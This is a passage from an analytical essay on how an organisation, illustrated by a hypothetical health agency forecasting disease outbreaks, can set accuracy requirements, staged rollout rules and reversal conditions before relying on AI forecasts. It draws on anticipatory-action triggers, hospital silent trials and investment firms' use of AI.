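Other researchers accept that human oversight often fails and try to specify when it can succeed. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act address at least the first two of these conditions. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, worries that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes checking them too, with measures such as fixed terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons.

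An analyst could meet all of these conditions and still be less accurate than the model. Similarly, the US examiners consider whether reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene, but not whether their interventions help.

People can sometimes improve on algorithms, contrary to the broadest reading of Green's criticism. Demand planners improved computer forecasts at three of four companies, and US weather forecasters beat raw model output for two decades. Researchers knew this only because someone had kept the original forecasts and scored the changes. These cases therefore support Green's demand for evidence more than his pessimism about what it will show.

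His proposal would be hard for organisations that forecast rare events to meet. There are only about five outbreaks a year, so the health agency could not prove within a reasonable time that its analysts catch more of them than the model does. If the law required this proof before the agency could use the forecasts, the agency might have to go back to relying on its analysts alone, even though nobody has proved their accuracy either.

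## How can an organisation set its own threshold?

An organisation can derive an accuracy requirement from how serious missed events and wasted precautions would be, and from the record of its current method. Humanitarian organisations already do something similar in anticipatory action, which means sending aid before a disaster based on a forecast. They agree in advance on a trigger, the forecast value at which they will act. Anticipation Hub's *Triggers* explains that this lets funds go out automatically, although some organisations rely on expert judgement instead. The closest real parallel to the health agency is OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, whose pilot schemes cover droughts, floods, cyclones and disease outbreaks.

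### The decision and its costs

"Use AI to anticipate outbreaks" is too vague to test. The agency could instead write, "On the first of each month, ship one standard package to every district with more than a 2% chance of an outbreak that month." *Anticipatory action* (2022) describes a rule that is about as precise, OCHA's drought trigger for Chad. Each month from March to June, staff check whether the forecast gives at least a 42.5% chance of below-average rain in at least a fifth of the region. A separate check of plant growth in September is a backup in case the forecast misses a drought.

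Sometimes this step shows that no suitable forecast exists. OCHA decided against a formal flood trigger for South Sudan because it had too little data and no validated flood forecasts. It still used the available data to start work before the rainy season in the areas most at risk.

The agency then estimates the cost of a shipment and the loss from an outbreak it hasn't prepared for, using ranges where it is uncertain. It knows the shipment cost well (1 unit), but its officials put the loss at 25 to 100 units. They should count only the harm that supplies would prevent, and write the range down before anyone sees the model's results, so that someone who likes the model can't choose an estimate that makes it pass.

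### The present method

Few organisations know how accurate their own staff are. The UK government has tried to find out through an internal forecasting tournament. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts since 2020 on the tournament's site, which ranked them by accuracy. The questions concern geopolitics, so a health department could not use the scores to judge how well it decides where to send supplies.

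An organisation should start this record while its present method is still in use. If the agency's analysts stopped forecasting when the model arrived, nobody could later tell whether the analysts or the model forecast better. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which combined the forecasts of several thousand people for a US think tank, has shut down, leaving only a read-only archive, so it no longer produces forecasts to compare with a model's.

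Suppose the agency's records show that its analysts have a hit rate (H) of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.08. The earlier expense formula then gives an expense of 0.236 units per decision.

### The requirement

A model is better than the analysts if its expected expense is below 0.236. With a loss of 50 units and a base rate of 1%, this means

F < 0.08 + 0.495(H − 0.7).

A model with a hit rate of 0.8 must therefore keep its false-alarm rate below about 13%. The agency's model would pass, because its false-alarm rate is 10%. Over 1,000 forecasts, the agency would reach eight outbreaks with the model instead of seven with the analysts, and would waste about 20 more shipments. It would also need a bigger budget, since it would send about 51 shipments a year with the model, compared with 41 with the analysts.

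The limit depends heavily on the estimated loss.

| Loss from an unprepared outbreak | Analysts' expense | Model's expense | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate at a hit rate of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.161 | 0.157 | 10.4% |
| 50 | 0.236 | 0.207 | 12.9% |
| 100 | 0.386 | 0.307 | 18.0% |

The model passes in every row, but only barely at a loss of 25. Every row assumes that the agency keeps shipping at 2%. If officials settled on a loss of 25, the decision threshold would move to 4%, and at a loss of 100 it would move to 1%. Either change would alter the hit and false-alarm rates. The agency can work out the model's new rates from its stored probabilities, but it can do the same for the analysts only if they wrote down probabilities and not just decisions.

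Uncertainty about the analysts' hit rate matters as much as uncertainty about the loss. If the estimate of 70% came from ten years of records, or about 48 outbreaks, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 57% to 83%. At a loss of 50, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for the model could then be from 6.5% to 19%. Scoring the model and the analysts on the same outbreaks reduces this problem.

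The agency can also loosen the requirement by changing what it ships. OCHA often chooses "no regrets" aid, which helps people even if the disaster doesn't happen. If supplies kept 40% of their value in districts without an outbreak, a false alarm would waste 0.6 units, and the acceptable false-alarm rate at a loss of 50 would rise from 13% to about 16%. Changing the supplies may be easier than finding a more accurate model.

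### Which standard?

The table compares outperforming the analysts with three other possible standards, again for a hit rate of 0.8 and a loss of 50. A panel of superforecasters is assumed to catch 85% of outbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 8%.

| Standard | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Does the agency's model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than no forecast | 39.6% | Yes |
| As good as the present analysts | 12.9% | Yes |
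| As good as the best humans | 5.5% | No |
| No more than 10% of outbreaks missed | None, since the model misses 20% | No |

An organisation that has no forecasts now should use the first standard, because a stricter one might lead it to reject a model that would save money or lives. Even this standard rules out some models. In the Polymarket tests by Li and colleagues, the four Claude models beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033 on the Brier score, but one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did significantly worse than the base rate (0.234 against 0.216).

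Comparing a model with present practice suits routine decisions that somebody already makes, such as the agency's. If the agency rejects the model, it keeps its analysts, so the model's cost should be compared with theirs. But if the present method is bad, almost any model can pass this test. If the analysts caught only 30% of outbreaks, a model that caught 40% with the same false-alarm rate would pass, even though it would cost more than never shipping unless that rate was below about 20%. A model should therefore have to beat the cheapest available policy as well as the analysts.

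The best-humans standard makes sense for rare decisions with enormous consequences, such as whether to evacuate an embassy. A government can afford a panel for such a decision, and using a less accurate source would be hard to justify just because the government's own staff were also less accurate than the panel. The agency makes 480 forecasts a year and could not afford a panel for them, since at $10,000 each they would cost $4.8 million. It would therefore make little sense for the agency to reject the model for being less accurate than a panel.

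A ceiling on the miss rate protects an organisation that could not survive a miss, or people who have a claim to protection whatever the expense. A dam operator might reasonably refuse any forecaster that misses more than one dangerous flood in 1,000, even if a less sensitive one had a lower average expense. But if the agency lowered its shipping threshold to meet a 10% ceiling, and its false-alarm rate rose to 20%, it would miss a third as many outbreaks as the analysts but have a higher expense, at 0.257. Showing that its miss rate was below 10% would also take 29 outbreaks without a miss, or about six years.

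The agency should therefore require the model to beat both the analysts and a policy of never shipping. It could also cap misses for any group of districts that would have no other help in an outbreak.

### The cost of waiting

Strict standards can do harm, because a worse method usually stays in use until a model passes. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves on self-driving cars. They found that introducing the cars when they were just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

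The agency's model would save 0.029 units per forecast compared with the analysts, or about 14 units a year. If the agency waited two years for a better model, it would lose 28 units, more than half the loss from an unprepared outbreak. The agency would gain nothing by waiting if it could use the present model now and switch later.

This assumes that the model is better than the analysts, which the agency doesn't know at the start. If the model's true hit rate were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the agency would lose about 33 units a year more by using it than by using the analysts. The agency would learn as much from a year of forecasts whether or not it acted on them, so it should run the model for a year without acting on it if it thinks there is more than about a 30% chance that the model is this bad. Such caution seems reasonable when the model has no record in the agency's own districts, but it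 would be harder to justify after two years with a good record.

### A margin and the weak spots

So far, the requirement has been that the model do at least as well as the analysts. If the model frees analysts' time worth 0.05 units per forecast, the agency could accept a model that was worse than the analysts by that amount, which would raise the acceptable false-alarm rate from 13% to 18%. If adopting the model would mean losing experienced analysts who would take years to replace, the agency should require the model to be better than the analysts by some margin. Either way, a formal test at a margin of 0.05 would take about 25 years. The agency can't wait that long, but it can limit how much depends on the model until it has more evidence.

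An organisation should also check the cases where good average performance is most likely to mislead. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme (UNDP), described one such case in The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*. His team finds only three publicly available conflict models useful, and only once fighting has begun. All of them seem unreliable at predicting the start of a new conflict.

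A model that forecasts outbreaks could have the same fault. Suppose 70% of outbreaks spread from a neighbouring district and 30% start in districts with no outbreak nearby. If the model caught 95% of the first kind and 45% of the second, its overall hit rate would be 0.8. If analysts caught 70% of each kind, the agency would do better to keep them in charge of forecasts for districts with no outbreak nearby, provided their false-alarm rate there was also acceptable.

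The agency should decide which questions lie outside the model's tested range before it sees the forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI that his movement had spent a lot of money and energy pursuing. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He kept his hopes, reasoning that such questions were probably outside the systems' competence, but admitted that he had rejected AI forecasts the first time they really challenged his worldview. He may have been right about the systems, but nobody can tell whether such an exception is just an excuse unless someone wrote it down beforehand.

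### Staged use

Hospitals often introduce AI tools in stages, starting with a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live cases but nobody who makes decisions sees the output. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital. The trial lasted six months and covered 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. In another hospital trial, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hiding the output ruled out automation bias and meant that a bad result could not delay anyone's care. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent phase to check calibration and to look for missing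 data, slow results and patients unlike those the model was built for.

The agency would learn less from a silent trial, because six months would include only 240 forecasts and two or three outbreaks. It could measure the false-alarm rate and find software faults, but it could check the hit rate only roughly. For example, it might require the model to catch at least three of the first five outbreaks. A model with a true hit rate of 0.8 would pass 94% of the time, but one with a hit rate of 0.4 would pass 32% of the time. This test is too weak to justify automatic use, but it may be enough to justify letting analysts see the forecasts.

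The conditions in this table are examples. The agency would have to set its own, and it would have to rely partly on judgement because it sees so few outbreaks.

| Stage | Evidence that permits it | Events that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The model beats the base rate on events after its release | A fault that staff can't explain |
| Advice beside the analyst's own forecast | A year with a false-alarm rate below 13% and at least three of five outbreaks caught | Analysts stop making independent estimates |
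| Selective review | Over at least ten outbreaks, the model's expense is below that of the analysts' own estimates | Three misses in a row, or a new model version |
| Automatic use for reversible decisions | Reviews rarely change these decisions, and the changes save nothing | Any of the events above, or a flood, new strain or changed case definition |

In the second stage, analysts record their own estimate before they see the model's and remain responsible for every decision. In the third, the agency acts on the model's forecast unless an analyst changes it, and analysts check only selected cases and a few random ones.

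The agency can recall an unopened package or send it to another district, so a mistaken shipment costs at most 1 unit, but it can't undo the deaths that follow when it fails to send a shipment. It could therefore let the software order shipments automatically but require a person to approve any plan to remove supplies from a district.

An organisation can also commit money in stages. For sudden disasters, the UN's emergency fund has a readiness stage and an action stage, and reserves the money for the second. The agency could load trucks when a forecast passes 1% and send them only if a later forecast passes 2%. This would save time without committing the agency to the full cost.

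A reversal should go only as far as the problem requires. If a flood hits six districts, analysts can take over those six while the model continues elsewhere. A new model version calls for more caution because it could change every forecast. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a fresh validation after changes to the model, prompts, knowledge sources or permissions.

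To go back to forecasting without the model, the agency also needs analysts who can still do it well. The same review recommends having a tested fallback before a system goes into full use. If the analysts haven't made a forecast in three years, they may no longer achieve their old hit rate of 0.7. The agency could have them forecast ten randomly chosen districts a month without the model, which would keep them in practice and show how accurate they are now.

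There is little evidence on how well such rules work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in health care, cites a finding that no formal guidance exists for silent trials. The review itself found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire models in practice, although many papers recommend that they do.

### Who uses these forecasts now?

Investment firms seem to have gone furthest in using LLM forecasts. A co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen told AFP that hedge funds were the quickest buyers, and a co-founder of its rival Mantic said that customers already used its forecasts in trading decisions (The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Both were describing their own companies' sales, and neither named a customer or said how accurate the forecasts had to be.

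Bridgewater, the investment firm that built the AIA Forecaster, uses AI both to advise its portfolio managers and to lead investment decisions itself under human control, according to finanzen.ch's *Schafft KI bessere Investment-Entscheidungen bei Aktien?* (2026). Its co-chief investment officer, Greg Jensen, says that both approaches have made money. Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say* reports that the firm's AI fund holds more than $4.5 billion, about 4% of the assets the firm manages. The fund has returned 13.2% a year since it began in late 2023. In 2026 it had gained 16.4% by 29 September, compared with 18.4% for the flagship fund over nine months.

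These returns don't show how accurate the fund's forecasts were, or how many of them came from LLMs. A fund can profit from mediocre forecasts if it makes its largest bets on the good ones. But Bridgewater limits the AI fund to a small share of its assets, which limits what its clients could lose if the system failed.

Other firms give AI a smaller role. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams to use AI to challenge their ideas rather than form them. Man Group's chief investment officer warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff depend too much on AI output.

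Bridgewater has set a numerical threshold for a related task, deciding which documents matter to an investor. In a test with the start-up Thinking Machines, it required 80% accuracy for trustworthy deployment, according to The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*. The best general-purpose model reached 78.2%, and a model the two companies had trained on investors' judgements reached 84.7%. Both companies stand to benefit from this result. An accuracy percentage also gives a missed warning the same weight as an irrelevant article, so the agency should not copy the method.

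Governments appear more cautious, at least in public. Mantic says it has worked for the British government. The think tank RAND finished an AI forecasting system in February 2026, and at The Economist's request it estimated a 20% chance that Iran's regime would fall or be replaced by the end of the year. Nobody had vetted that forecast, but RAND's Anthony Vassalo said people customarily vet the inputs and outputs of forecasts that government agencies commission. RAND's paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* presents forecasting as a complement to intelligence analysts' methods, such as scenario planning.

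UN agencies, the Dutch foreign ministry and the EU's diplomatic service use conflict forecasts from CAST and VIEWS, models that learn from data on past violence and do not appear to be LLM forecasters. An accuracy requirement can't prevent the misuse of such forecasts. Scognamillo warns that a forecast of unrest may tempt a government to crack down in advance. When the UN's migration agency predicted that 304,362 people in Somalia would leave their homes within three months, it published less geographical detail than it had.

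None of these accounts gives the largest forecast error that a fund or government would accept. Some users may have private limits, but an organisation that wants to set its own has no public example to copy.

### Objections

An agency can calculate where its choice would change instead of putting a price on an outbreak, which some people say nobody can do, particularly for the deaths. If it used the model instead of the analysts, it would reach one more outbreak per 1,000 forecasts but send about 21 more shipments, including the one that reaches the outbreak. Officials therefore need only decide whether reaching that outbreak is worth the extra shipments. If they think it is, they should prefer the model, whether the true loss is 25 units or 100. Declining to choose doesn't avoid this judgement because, as *Anticipatory action* points out, any trigger already has the loss from error built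 into it.

The calculation leaves out who bears the loss. A model might catch more outbreaks overall but fewer in remote districts that publish little online. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk analyses written by LLMs, makes the related point that a sound estimation method is not enough to justify using the resulting system. That decision also depends on unequal effects and on who holds power. The agency should report missed outbreaks separately for remote districts and let officials who answer to the public decide what inequality is acceptable.

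Another objection is that people will game any threshold. Judging the model by expected cost instead of hit rate alone removes the incentive to recommend shipments everywhere. Developers can also tune a system to old questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that start-ups rerun their systems on snapshots of past data to see which changes would have improved the forecasts. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but after many rounds its score on those questions will overstate its accuracy. Live tests like those run by Metaculus avoid this problem, and the agency can run its own by storing every forecast before the month begins.

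The agency's own staff could also cheat if they decided after the fact whether a cluster of cases was an outbreak, because they could turn a miss into a correct forecast. Somebody outside the forecasting team should decide instead, without seeing the forecast. These precautions won't stop all gaming, but without a written requirement, a supplier or manager could call any result good enough.

The objection that models change faster than standards is partly right, because the evidence that a model meets the agency's requirement goes out of date, often before the agency knows the model's hit rate with any precision. The requirement itself doesn't change when a new model arrives, since it depends on the agency's costs, its base rate and its analysts' record.

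The agency can slow this down by skipping unnecessary upgrades, since newer versions don't always forecast better and may cost more for little gain. In Bridgewater's document test, GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. When a supplier withdraws a version, the agency has to switch, and it should give the replacement less freedom until the new model has its own record. If suppliers withdrew versions every year, the agency might never get past selective review. It would still save money if the model was better than the analysts, but it would have to keep paying people to check the model.
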